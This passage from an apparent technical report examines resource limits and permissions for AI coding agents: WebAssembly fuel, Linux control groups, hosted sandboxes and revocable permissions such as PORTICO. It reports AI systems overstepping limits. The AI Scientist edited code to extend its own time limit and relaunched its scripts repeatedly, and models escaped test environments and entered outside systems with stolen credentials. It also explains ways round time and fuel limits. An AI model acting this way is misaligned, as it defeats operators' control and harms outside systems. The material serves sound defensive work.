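IronClaw runs each tool as a WebAssembly program with fuel. Akamai, a company that runs servers around the world, has a similar product in preview. Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* describes running the agent in WebAssembly and the code it writes in a restricted JavaScript or Python runtime inside that. Neither the agent nor its code can raise the limits.

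Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is an interpreter for part of Python. According to the company's page on Monty's design, the interpreter is written from scratch in Rust and is not standard Python compiled to WebAssembly. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* describes limits on memory, execution time and nested calls, but none on the number of instructions.

| | Memory | Computation and time | Calls outside the sandbox |
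|---|---|---|---|
| IronClaw | 10 MB by default | 10 million units of fuel and 60 seconds by default | Approved web addresses only, with a limited rate per tool |
| Akamai | No figure given | About a minute per step | Blocked unless the operator allows them |
| Monty | Set by the operator | Seconds of execution, set by the operator | 1,000 per session by default |

IronClaw limits a tool to ten million instructions of fuel and 60 seconds of running time. Ten million instructions take about a hundredth of a second, so a tool that only computes will run out of fuel long before 60 seconds. The 60-second limit matters for tools that wait for a reply from the web.

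Parts of IronClaw run outside WebAssembly. Its module list includes a separate Docker container for running commands, where fuel does not apply. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that the WebAssembly sandbox covers tools that the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to agents over a common protocol. They warn that a sandbox is effective only if it controls every relevant effect of the code.

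### What Monty's limits miss

Monty can block some large allocations before they happen. If a script tries to create a string of a trillion copies of "x", Monty calculates the size from the inputs and immediately returns an error. For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine a May 2026 release, and Monty's limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised.

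The time limit is less exact. Pydantic's *Resource limits*, a companion list of known limitations, explains that Monty checks the clock every 256 instructions. A single Python instruction can start a long operation inside the interpreter, and Monty doesn't check the clock during some of these operations. The time limit also excludes the time spent compiling the script.

A very short script can run far past Monty's time limit, because Monty does not check the limit while comparing nested tuples. If a script repeats `x = (x, x)`, each repetition makes a pair that contains the previous value twice. The structure takes up little memory, but a comparison follows every path through it, and the number of paths doubles each time. After 40 repetitions there are about 1.1 trillion paths, which would take 18 minutes to follow at a billion a second. Only a deadline outside the interpreter can stop the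 comparison sooner.

Counting Python instructions would not help, because the whole comparison counts as only one instruction. Fuel would help if the whole Python interpreter ran inside WebAssembly, since every step of the comparison would then use fuel. But this is slower. Pydantic's *Monty* reports the company's own measurements, in which starting a new sandbox took 0.8 milliseconds with Monty and 16 with Wasmtime. The test favoured Monty, because its workers were already running while Wasmtime started from nothing.

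Monty's clock also stops whenever a script waits for a host function, so a function that takes a minute adds nothing to the measured time, as Pydantic notes. The operator can add a deadline in real time, but it restarts after each host call. With a two-second deadline and 1,000 host calls, a script could execute for more than half an hour unless the operator also limited its total execution time.

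### Cheap calls that cause expensive work

Fuel has the same weakness in a more general form, because it counts only instructions inside the runtime, and one call can start a large amount of work elsewhere. Suppose a script needs 100 instructions to prepare a request to a paid service. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill made about 15,000 calls. At that rate, they would have used only 1.5 million units of fuel, less than a sixth of IronClaw's default for a single run.

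The extra work can also fall on the host. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) describes a flaw in Wasmtime, disclosed in February 2026, that let a program use Wasmtime's standard host functions to make the host allocate an arbitrarily large amount of memory. This could crash the host even though the program stayed within its own memory.

The developers added limits on how much the host allocates for a program. According to the Bytecode Alliance, they set these limits very high in older versions, at 2 GiB for example, so that existing software would keep working. A program restricted to 10 MB of its own memory could therefore still make the host allocate about 200 times as much. Tenable's *CVE-2026-27204* confirms that the patched older versions remain exposed by default, while versions from 42.0.0 on have safer defaults. Operators who patched an older version still had to lower the limits by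 hand.

### Charging for host calls

The host can deduct extra fuel for each call, much as Telescript's places charged teleclicks. If it deducts a million units for each database query, a tool with 10 million can make at most ten queries. But a fixed deduction suits only calls that need similar amounts of work. A query that compares all 200,000 customer records with one another can be as short as one that looks up a single postcode, yet it needs far more computation. Even Ethereum, where developers can measure every operation, has repeatedly had to correct its gas charges.

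Counting calls is simpler. Besides Monty's limit of 1,000, a third-party copy of IronClaw's documentation lists limits of 60 requests a minute and 500 an hour for each tool. Some other defaults in that copy differ from those in the source code, so an operator should check the figures. At the accounting agent's average of about $3.30 a call, 500 calls an hour would still cost about $1,700, and ten tools could each make 500.

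A timeout on each call protects the caller more than the service. IronClaw's interface definition sets a default timeout of 30 seconds for web requests. After that the tool stops waiting, but the server may keep working on the request and charge for it.

The service can enforce its own limit, such as by cancelling any database query that runs for more than five seconds. This works no matter who sends the query or how little fuel sending it used. An operator can set such a limit on a company's own database, but for an outside service they have to rely on whatever spending caps the supplier offers.

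Telescript and Ethereum avoided part of this problem because a program and any program it called drew on the same budget. An agent's script could pass its remaining budget to a service only if the service used the same units and enforced them. Most web services don't, so the operator can also block calls to them, as Akamai does by default, but the script then can't do any task that needs them.

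## Memory and processor limits on agents' code: measurements from 144 software tasks

WebAssembly fuel can limit only code that runs inside a WebAssembly runtime. Coding agents mostly run ordinary Linux programs, such as compilers, package managers and test suites, and these often start other programs. Operators limit them with control groups, a Linux kernel feature that measures and restricts the combined resource use of a set of programs. Choosing the limits is hard because an agent's memory use can rise more than tenfold for a second or two and then fall.

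### How control groups work

Every process, or running program, belongs to exactly one control group, and the groups form a tree. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), part of the kernel's documentation, explains that a new process starts in the same group as the process that created it. A script can't escape a memory limit by starting ten helpers, because the kernel adds up the memory of all eleven processes. A limit also applies to every group further down the tree. If an operator limits an agent to 2 GB and each of its commands to 1.5 GB, two commands running at once must share the 2 GB.

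The kernel offers two main limits on a group's memory:

- **The soft limit, `memory.high`.** Above this level the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to take memory back, for instance by discarding copies of files that it can read from disk again. It never kills a process for passing the soft limit, and in extreme conditions memory use can keep rising.
- **The hard limit, `memory.max`.** If a group reaches this level and the kernel cannot free enough memory, it kills a process in the group. The operator can tell it to kill the whole group instead, so that half a program doesn't keep running.

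Suppose a group has a soft limit of 1 GB and a hard limit of 2 GB. A script that needs 900 MB runs normally. One that needs 1.2 GB slows down but may still finish. One that keeps requesting memory becomes increasingly slow, and if it reaches 2 GB, the kernel kills it. Heo recommends the soft limit as the main control because the slowdown gives other software time to grant the group more memory or end its work.

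Processor time is easier to ration, since a process that gets less of it takes longer. For example, a limit of 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000 gives a group of processes half a processor. An endless loop would run forever at half speed, so the operator also needs a time limit.

The kernel can also freeze a group, which pauses all its processes until something unfreezes them. The processes lose no work. Freezing them can keep a memory shortage from getting worse, but it doesn't free the memory they already hold for other processes to use.

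### What the agents used

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memory and processor time coding agents use when nothing limits them. The study ran Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software engineering problems, with each task in its own container. Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed over the internet, attempted 33 tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on a local graphics processor, attempted the same 33 and 78 others. This made 144 runs on 111 different tasks.

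The median run took about eight minutes. Early in a run, memory use stayed at about 185 MB, nearly all of it by Claude Code. When the agent ran tests or installed a package, memory use typically jumped to between 500 MB and 2 GB, stayed there for one or two seconds and fell back. Peak memory use ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across runs. In the LLM-in-Sandbox experiment, where the tasks were not about programming, a container needed about 200 MB at its peak.

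An agent uses the same shell tool for commands that need very little memory and commands that need a lot. Commands for looking through files added 4.5 MB to memory use on average, and commands for Git, which records changes to code, added 13.5 MB. One in twenty of Haiku's test commands added more than 518 MB. Memory use also differed greatly between projects. The average peak during a shell command was 4 GB in pydicom, a library for medical images, and 291 MB in streamlink, a streaming tool.

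Processor use was low. On a machine with 24 cores, Haiku's runs used an average of 13.2 per cent of one core and GLM's used 7.6 per cent. The agents spent 40 to 45 per cent of the total time waiting for the model and 13 to 24 per cent running commands. Preparing the container and starting Claude Code took the rest.

The true memory peaks were probably somewhat higher than the measured ones, because the researchers sampled memory use once a second and could miss the top of a burst that lasted only a second or two. The kernel records a control group's highest memory use in `memory.peak`, which would have included those bursts.

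The bursts also coincided with commands less often for GLM than for Haiku. For Haiku, 98.5 per cent of the readings above 300 MB came while a command was running, compared with 67.3 per cent for GLM. A limit on each command might therefore have missed about a third of GLM's high readings.

### Tests that leave memory behind

Agents often rerun the same tests. Zheng and colleagues counted a "retry group" whenever an agent made three or more shell calls in a row with the same test command. They found such groups in 28 of Haiku's 33 runs and 108 of GLM's 111, and the longest had 56 repetitions. A retry group isn't always a sign of trouble. An edit made with a separate tool would not interrupt the count, so the agent may be rerunning the tests after every edit, as a careful programmer does.

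Repeated tests can still cause a memory problem. In the worst case, they left 502 MB in use. A limit high enough for the first test run might therefore kill the fifth, even though the agent ran the same command.

The researchers attribute the growth to test runs that don't clean up after themselves, but they don't identify what held the memory. A process normally releases its memory when it ends, but some tests may have left processes running in the background. The kernel also keeps copies of recently read files and counts them toward the group's memory. These copies are harmless because the kernel can discard them when it needs the space, whereas a leftover background process keeps its memory until something kills it.

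### Whether anything predicts the peak

The number of tokens the model wrote was almost useless for predicting peak memory. The correlation was −0.14, so a straight-line fit would explain about 2 per cent of the variation. A command of a few tokens can run a project's whole test suite, so token count need not track memory use. The number of conversation rounds predicted memory no better, but it predicted running time moderately well, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.82.

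Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that records of past runs are "statistically meaningless" for setting an agent's limits. They ran one task three times, and each run produced a different solution. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, so the longest took 1.8 times as long as the shortest.

This is weak evidence for a strong claim. Three runs of one task can't show how much running times usually vary, and the researchers report no repeated measurements of memory. Their other results suggest that records of past runs might help. If memory depends mainly on what a command does, and pydicom's commands regularly need 4 GB, then an operator who has seen one agent work on pydicom has good reason to give the next one more than 1 GB. Such records would not help with a project that no agent has worked on before.

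### Reserving for the peak or for the average

The most extreme run, on pydicom, peaked at 4,060 MB of memory but averaged only 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. If an operator reserves the peak for every agent, the researchers' 128 GB machine can hold about 32 agents like this one, and more than 90 per cent of its memory goes unused. Reserving only the average makes room for about 480, but each agent's first large burst then takes it far over its limit, and the kernel kills a process.

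The second plan would also fail for lack of processors. At Haiku's average processor use, 480 agents would need about 63 cores, and the machine has 24. Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory, not processor time, limits how many agents fit on a machine. This is true if the operator reserves enough memory for the peaks, but with smaller reservations the processors run out at about 180 agents.

A better plan lies between the two. Limits can add up to more memory than the machine has, as Heo notes, because the groups rarely all reach them at once. Suppose an operator runs 150 agents like the one on pydicom and lets each use up to 4.1 GB. Between bursts each agent uses about 230 MB, or 35 GB in total. The remaining 93 GB has room for 24 simultaneous bursts. The researchers report that agents spend less than 2 per cent of their time at peak demand, so on average fewer than three of the 150 would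 be in a burst at once. If the bursts are independent, the 25 simultaneous bursts needed to exceed the machine's memory would be extremely unlikely.

But the bursts may not be independent. Memory peaked about 65 per cent of the way through an average run, so agents that start together will tend to reach their heaviest tests together. Agents working on the same faulty project could also all start the same runaway process. The operator needs a way to decide what happens when too many bursts coincide.

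### A limit for each command

Zheng and colleagues built a controller, also called AgentCgroup, that limits each command separately and slows work down before killing it. It works as follows:

1. Before running a command, the agent can declare roughly how much memory it expects to need, such as "memory:high" for a test suite or "memory:low" for reading a file.
2. A small program around the shell creates a new control group for the command, inside the agent's own group, and sets a soft limit that depends on the declaration. When the command ends, this program records its peak memory and running time and removes the group.
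3. If memory runs short, eBPF programs in the kernel delay the memory requests of less important work. If that is not enough, the controller freezes the work.
4. If a command fails anyway, the controller adds a message in plain English to its error output, with the peak memory and a suggestion to attempt less at once. The agent can then run one test file, for example, instead of the whole suite.

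The declaration is sensible because it doesn't require a numerical prediction. Models' predictions of memory are typically wrong by a factor of almost four or more, but an agent can tell a test suite from a file read without a number. If it declares too little, the command slows down or fails, and the agent receives a message explaining why. Nothing similar corrects an agent that declares "high" for everything. An operator could compare the declarations with the recorded peaks and ignore those of an agent that always declares more than it uses.

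The separate groups are useful even without the rest of the design. When a whole container has one hard limit, the kernel may kill the agent's own software instead of the test that used up the memory. Zheng and colleagues warn that this destroys minutes of accumulated context and that a retry may take an entirely different path. If the limit applies only to the command, the kernel kills only the command, and the agent receives an error it can act on.

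The case for working inside the kernel is weaker. The researchers argue that ordinary monitoring software takes tens of milliseconds to react, by which time a burst may be over. But the bursts they measured last one or two seconds, so a reaction after 50 milliseconds would come near the start. Memory would grow by 150 MB in that time at the fastest rate they recorded, 3 GB per second. Reacting in the kernel therefore helps most on a machine with very little memory to spare. Their objection applies better to cluster software that changes limits once a minute, which is far too slow for these bursts.

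### Three replayed runs

The researchers tested the controller by replaying recorded memory use from earlier runs at 50 times the original speed. They replayed three recordings at once, one with high priority and two with low priority. The recordings peaked at 421, 406 and 406 MB, which add up to 1,233 MB.

With only 1,100 MB available and no controller, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes, so two of the three survived. With the controller, all three finished. The controller delayed the low-priority processes 239 times, and the high-priority one took 2.8 per cent longer. Zheng and colleagues report this as an increase in survival from 66 to 100 per cent.

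A separate test with 1,300 MB measured how long the high-priority process waited for memory. The 95th percentile, the wait that only one request in twenty exceeded, fell by 29 per cent, from 71 to 50 milliseconds. The median wait hardly changed.

These results show little more than that the mechanism can work. Survival differed by a single process. Replaying at 50 times normal speed turns a two-second burst into one of 40 milliseconds, which favours a very fast controller more than real work would. The comparison was with no protection, so it's unclear how much of the benefit an operator could get from ordinary soft limits. The test also needed a version of Linux with experimental patches that the kernel's developers were still reviewing.

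The test left out the two features that depend on the agent's intelligence, because a recording cannot declare its resource needs or respond to a message. The researchers plan to test these features with live agents.

Slowing a process also helps only if another one finishes and releases its memory. The shortage in the test was 133 MB, and it ended as soon as one process passed its peak. If three agents each held 400 MB and needed another 400 MB to finish, slowing them would not help, and the controller would eventually have to kill one.

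### Limits of hosted code tools

Many developers leave these decisions to a company that runs the code for them, as Anthropic does in its container. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes another such service, in which the developer chooses a container with 1 (the default), 4, 16 or 64 GB of memory and cannot change the size later. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a sandbox that accepts up to 100 MB of files per request and doesn't allow the agent to install libraries. The table compares the three as of late 2026.

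| | Memory | Time limit | Network | After a period without use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 GiB | 90 seconds for a block of Python in the mode where scripts can call tools; a maximum for every tool call | None | Saves the container after about 5 minutes and can restore it until 30 days after its creation |
| OpenAI | 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB | A timeout for each shell command | Off by default; approved addresses only | Deletes the container and its data after 20 minutes |
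| Google Cloud | No figure given | No figure given | None | Keeps the state for up to 14 days |

Google's *Code execution* describes another, simpler tool that lets a model write a short Python program, look at the result and try again. According to a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API*, these programs could run for at most 30 seconds and had no access to files.

OpenAI charges more for containers with more memory, so sizing one for peak rather than average use raises the price. According to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, a session costs $0.03 with 1 GB and $1.92 with 64 GB, which is proportional to the memory. The pydicom tests would not fit into the default container. They would probably just fit into 4 GB, since OpenAI runs the agent's loop outside the container, but a cautious developer would choose 16 GB. At that rate, 16 GB would cost $0.48 a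 session, for memory that the agent needs less than 2 per cent of the time. Most of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured need far less, so a developer could start with a small container and move to a larger one only after a failure. But the agent would then have to copy its files across and rerun the failed command.

Running the agent's loop outside the sandbox also makes a failure less serious. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* distinguishes the trusted runtime, which runs the agent's main software, from the sandbox, which runs code that may be unsafe. If a script uses up all the sandbox's memory, the conversation with the model survives. A restart also takes less time than in the AgentCgroup measurements, where preparing the container and starting the agent took between 31 and 48 per cent of the total time. Google Cloud reports that a new sandbox can take up to two minutes from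 a cold start but usually starts in seconds after that.

OpenAI's hosted shell also limits how much text a command can return. The model sets a maximum for each command, and if the output is longer, the service keeps the beginning and end and marks the gap (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). Without this limit, a test suite that prints a million characters would fill the model's context.

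### Agents that work for hours

The AgentCgroup runs lasted minutes. A limit of 30 or 90 seconds suits the short calculations that hosted code tools were first built for. Agents in late 2026 often take on work that would take a skilled person a day, and parts of it, such as training a model or running a large test suite, can take hours of computing.

An agent can divide long work into blocks and save its progress after each. The slow record-matching script needed five and a half hours, which is at least 220 blocks of 90 seconds. If the agent makes one model call per block with 20,000 tokens of context, it reads 4.4 million tokens. At the GPT-5 prices used earlier, those tokens cost about 55 cents even if all of them are cached. The container costs about 28 cents at Anthropic's rate of 5 cents an hour. A short time limit can therefore cost more in tokens than it saves in computing, although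 here it also gives the agent a good reason to find the faster script.

In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *New Hosted Shell Tool in responses API*, a developer complained that the limit on idle time can cause a container to expire while the model spends 20 minutes thinking without using it. According to OpenAI, any operation on the container restarts the 20-minute period, so the developer's software can keep it alive by checking its status every few minutes. But these checks could also keep an abandoned container alive indefinitely, so the software needs its own deadline. OpenAI advises developers to treat containers as temporary and store anything important elsewhere.

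Saving an idle container and restoring it later, as Anthropic does, suits long work better. The developer doesn't lose files because the model was slow, and Anthropic doesn't have to keep memory free for an idle container. The price is also easy to bound, since a container that ran nonstop for its full 30 days would cost at most $36, not counting the model's tokens.

Long tasks still need a limit on total running time, since an agent can run one 90-second command after another for days. OpenAI also recommends that developers who run the commands on their own machines enforce a separate timeout, even when the model has suggested one.

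Memory that tests leave in use is a bigger problem the longer an agent works. If every ten minutes of work left another 500 MB in use, which is close to the worst case Zheng and colleagues saw in a whole run, a 5 GiB container would fill up in less than two hours. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how memory use grows as an agent works for a full day.

If each command has its own control group, the surrounding software can have the kernel kill everything left in that group when the command ends, including processes that are just starting. This would remove a forgotten test server, but also a server that the agent meant to use in its next step. The agent would have to declare which processes to keep, and the operator would have to count their memory against the agent's total.

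## Permissions and who can change the limits: The AI Scientist and revocable permissions

A control group limits an agent's commands only if the agent cannot change the group's settings. In 2024, when experiments run by The AI Scientist, an AI research system, took too long, the system tried to edit the code that set its time limit. An agent's permissions determine whether it can change its own limits and whether its code can use other computers, where local limits do not apply.

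### The AI Scientist's runaway experiments

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed The AI Scientist with university researchers to automate research in machine learning. The system proposes an idea, edits a program that people have written as a starting point, runs experiments and writes a paper on the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, explains that it had very little sandboxing and describes several problems:

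- In one run, the system wrote an experiment script that launched itself again. The number of Python processes kept growing until somebody intervened.
- In another, it changed the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, after every training step. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte.
- When experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to allow more time instead of making the experiment faster.

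The system's job was to change code until an experiment worked, so editing the time limit need not imply any intention to escape control.

A time limit might not have prevented the first two problems. If the software stops only the original script, its copies keep running. A script can also fill a disk long before it reaches the time limit. At 100 MB each, 10,000 checkpoints take up a terabyte. A cap on the number of processes, which control groups can enforce, would have limited the copies, and a disk quota would have limited the space the checkpoints took up.

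The researchers recommended running the system in a container with limited storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search service for scientific papers. They also saw benefits from the lack of restrictions. They had forgotten to create a folder for results in one of their starting programs, and the system found and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. This repair required neither unlimited storage nor an editable time limit, so a sandbox would also allow it as long as the folder was in an area where the code could write.

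### More freedom in later versions

The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), no longer needs a starting program. A model writes the first experiment scripts from scratch, and later scripts correct or improve earlier ones. The system runs each script in a Python interpreter as soon as the model writes it. Each experiment can take up to an hour, and a whole paper up to 15 hours. The settings allow 57 experiments over four stages, and several can run at once, so a 15-hour limit on elapsed time can permit far more than 15 hours of computing.

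The system also uses the time limit to guide how much it does. In the third stage, if experiments finish much sooner than the limit, it suggests more complex ones. Raising the limit can therefore increase the computing that an ordinary run uses, as well as the maximum it could use.

The paper gives these time limits in an appendix, and its main text does not describe a sandbox. learn-traeai's *AI Scientist v2*, a course page, quotes a warning from Sakana's code repository that the company cannot guarantee safety, because the generated code may install dangerous packages, use the web without control or start unintended processes. Users have to provide their own protection. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the system's papers scored higher when it had more computing power, so a system trying to write better papers would benefit from a longer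 time limit.

Another research system, described in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), lets its coding agent set the timeout for its own code up to a fixed ceiling, so the agent can give a slow statistical model more time. The software caps storage separately.

### Who can change a limit

A limit does not reliably constrain generated code that can overwrite it. Suppose a script contains the line `max_hours = 2` and stops itself after two hours. An agent that can edit the script can change the 2 to 20. If a separate program stops all of the script's processes after two hours, the edit does not extend the run.

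An agent may still be able to change a limit that is stored outside its script. A script with administrator rights might raise its own memory limit, and an agent with the password to a cloud account might raise the account's quota. An operator needs to know which accounts can change each limit and whether the agent can use any of them.

### A scale of enforcement strength

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* offers a scale for comparing such protections. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026. It scores seven parts of a sandbox separately, including resource limits, network access and credentials. The table shows the levels as the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines them.

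| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing enforces a limit | A script with unrestricted memory |
| 1: cooperative | The code can ignore, bypass or reverse the limit | A time limit in a script that the agent can edit |
| 2: software | A separate program enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | A service that ends each session after a set time |
| 3: kernel | The operating-system kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session | A filter that permanently blocks certain requests to the kernel |
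| 4: structural | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | A sandbox with no network device |

The scale combines whether the code can get around a limit with whether the operator can change it, which makes control groups hard to place. The guide puts them at level 3, but an operator can raise a group's memory limit at any time, so by the guide's definition they belong at level 2. Raising the limit is useful when a command legitimately needs more memory, and being able to do so does no harm if the agent cannot raise it too.

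The guide also requires resource limits to be enforced from outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights inside it could disable limits enforced there. It does not count billing quotas as resource limits, since they do not stop a script from filling the machine's memory. Excluding them is reasonable for protecting the machine, but it means a sandbox could get the highest score for resource limits and still allow a bill like the accounting agent's $50,000.

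The project has scored 26 products, and none covers all seven parts well. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in virtual machines, gets level 4 for isolation and for resource limits but only level 1 for credentials, because the code can read any secret keys the operator supplies. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which gives "a false sense of security". The scores are provisional. The project is still awaiting community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly all the scores come from products' documentation instead of hands-on tests.

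### Credentials and uncounted computing

Suppose an operator limits a script to one processor and 1 GB of memory but gives it a key to the company's cloud account. The script sends a short request that starts 100 large machines at $2 an hour each. It finishes within a second and uses only a few megabytes, so it stays within every local limit. The machines cost $4,800 a day, and deleting the sandbox doesn't stop them.

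Network access can have a similar effect without a key if the script can reach a service that accepts work from anyone or has weak security. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which a configuration error connected its models to the internet during cybersecurity tests and the models entered real outside systems.

TechRadar discusses another case, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in its proxy, the program that handled its outside connections. They then used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on limited public information, TechRadar estimates that the network restrictions were at level 2 and the credentials at level 0 or 1. A level describes how a barrier should work, but a flaw can still break the barrier.

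A proxy can also keep keys away from generated code. The script sends a request without a key, and the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, adds the key and passes the request on. The scoring guide puts this at level 4 because the key never enters the sandbox, so the script cannot copy it. But the script could still use the proxy to start 100 machines, so the proxy has to check what each request does and keep count of what the script has used. The operator can also ask the cloud provider to cap the number of machines on the account. This covers requests that bypass the proxy, provided the key does not allow the script to raise the cap.

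### Permissions that end with a step

An agent may need a powerful permission for only a few minutes of a long task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when the agent keeps the permission afterwards, and presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws such permissions. PORTICO runs between a coding agent and its tools and checks every tool call.

A PORTICO permission covers a particular kind of action on a particular resource, such as editing one file. Before the task begins, somebody writes a contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, when each temporary permission ends, and what is always forbidden. In one example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. The work starts in a file called `api.py` and continues in `serialization.py`:

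1. At the start, the agent can read and edit `api.py` and run its tests.
2. The agent tries to read some notes on packaging. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues handles, which are temporary references that work only for this task, this file and the permitted actions. The agent can use them from its next turn.
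4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's list of tools.
6. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO refuses before the call can affect the file.

The agent can ask for a permission, but it cannot add one to the contract or decide when one ends. PORTICO acts on the results of tests it launched itself, signals from the software that manages the work, and instructions from an authenticated person. If the agent just writes that it has completed a step, PORTICO records the statement and changes nothing. The example contract also ends the permission when the current phase of work ends, because an agent could otherwise keep the permission by never getting the tests to pass.

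After a permission ends, the agent needs a new grant before it can use the file again. That grant requires a new event, such as human approval or the start of another phase. By contrast, access that a user approves "for this session" stays open until the session ends, so the agent still has it if it later makes a mistake or reads a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what the agent has done with it. Text the agent has read stays in its context, and a cloud machine it has started keeps running. PORTICO's permissions specify actions and resources but not amounts, so an agent with permission to run tests could run them a thousand times. An operator would still need limits on memory, time and spending.

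### What withdrawal prevented

To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file whose permission should have ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed them. PORTICO also blocked the forbidden writes in all six scripted tests, while the other version carried them out. Six tests with a live model, covering file changes, Git and network access, gave the same result.

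These results show that the mechanism works. Because the tests were designed to provoke agents into trying to misuse old permissions, they do not measure how often agents do so in ordinary work.

Larger tests with Qwen3-Coder compared PORTICO with simpler restrictions. The coding tasks in the table are 185 runs in which the agent often needed more than its initial permissions allowed. The tempting resources are forbidden files and services that were within the agent's reach in 85 other runs.

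| | Coding tasks completed | Coding runs that stayed within the task | Runs with a forbidden action, with tempting resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Fixed general list of permissions | 97% | 92% | 82% |
| Ordinary sandbox | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| PORTICO without temporary permissions | 21% | 100% | 0% |
| PORTICO | 87% | 100% | 0% |

The same contract defined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scoring program counted as forbidden, so the zeros mainly show that PORTICO enforced the contract. If the contract wrongly allowed a dangerous action, PORTICO would allow it too and the score would stay at zero.

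Santos-Grueiro also tested whether an agent should see options it doesn't currently have permission to use. In 20 runs where the agent saw only what it could use or request, PORTICO refused 67 actions, compared with 84 when the agent saw a broader list. In another set of tasks, PORTICO refused more actions with the shorter list (48) than with the broader one (39). No forbidden action got through in either set, so checking each call when the agent makes it seems to matter more than hiding the options.

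### What withdrawal cost

The agent completed 161 of the 185 coding runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 with the fixed general list and 180 with the ordinary sandbox. Each grant also takes an extra turn, because the agent has to request a permission before using it.

On 14 tasks from real open-source Python projects, every method succeeded every time. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 further combinations of task and model setup, while a version that never withdrew permissions succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended a permission too early or gave no way to renew it, and to models that did not request it again.

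A breakdown of 80 failed runs, which evidently covers more than the 24 failures in the main coding test, lists four causes. In 30 runs, PORTICO was too cautious around misleading or malicious text and may have blocked harmless actions nearby. In 20, the temporary permission was too narrow, and in 15, the agent had no way to request what it needed. The other 15 failed because of the model's own instability, and several of these succeeded on another attempt.

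Withdrawing permissions may reduce task completion less for stronger models. With PORTICO, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed all three tasks tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one, but it also completed only one when PORTICO's permissions never ended, so withdrawing them did not cause its failures. With full access, GPT-5.5 completed all three tasks but went beyond the task in two. Three tasks are too few to estimate a success rate.

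### Quotas and permissions together on Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) combines permissions with limits on amounts. The design is for agents that look after services on Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. Such an agent might investigate why a payment service is failing and then restart it.

The agent's scripts run in a sandbox with one processor, 1 GiB of memory, 512 MiB of temporary disk space and no credentials, usually without outside network access. The agent can reach Kubernetes only through a gateway, which checks both the tool and its arguments in each request, because the same tool that sets a service to three copies can also stop it by setting it to zero.

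Each agent and session also has a budget for tool calls, changes, tokens and money. A circuit breaker stops the agent and alerts a person after repeated failures, or when a change has not improved the problem. This would help if, for example, an agent kept restarting a service whose real fault was in its database. The agent's freedom depends on the action and on where it takes place:

| Action | Development | Staging (final tests before release) | Production |
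|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | People receive notice | A person must approve |
| Delete something | A person must approve | A person must approve | Forbidden |

Kubernetes repeats some of the gateway's checks, so they still apply if an agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. A separate team controls the agent's cloud permissions, so an agent that can edit its own Kubernetes settings can't use those settings to gain wider access to the cloud.

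The sample rules, which Podala Narasimha calls illustrative, forbid an agent from reducing a service to zero copies but set no maximum. An agent whose script uses no more than one processor could therefore request 1,000 copies of a service. In production, a person would have to notice the number before approving the request. Kubernetes can also cap the total resources of a group of services, and that cap would apply to every request. The sample gateway rules also block restarts of services in development, although the table makes such changes automatic there. Podala Narasimha lists this kind of inconsistency between policies as a remaining risk.

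No one has yet published a test of the design. Podala Narasimha proposes experiments to measure how many attacks it stops and how much it slows agents down, but reports no results.

### Blocked work and tired approvers

Narrow permissions can stop useful work. Without temporary permissions, the completion rate was 21 per cent. Temporary permissions recovered most of the loss, but only because somebody had predicted what each task might need. Those needs are harder to predict for a new problem. A contract for the chemistry run in the LLM-in-Sandbox experiment would probably not have mentioned Java or OPSIN.

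One answer is to give the agent broad permissions only inside a sandbox. It can safely write files and install software freely in a disposable container with enforced limits and no credentials, though the chemistry run would also have needed access to a few download sites. Narrow, temporary permissions are then necessary mainly for databases, cloud accounts, paid services and other things the operator cannot throw away and replace.

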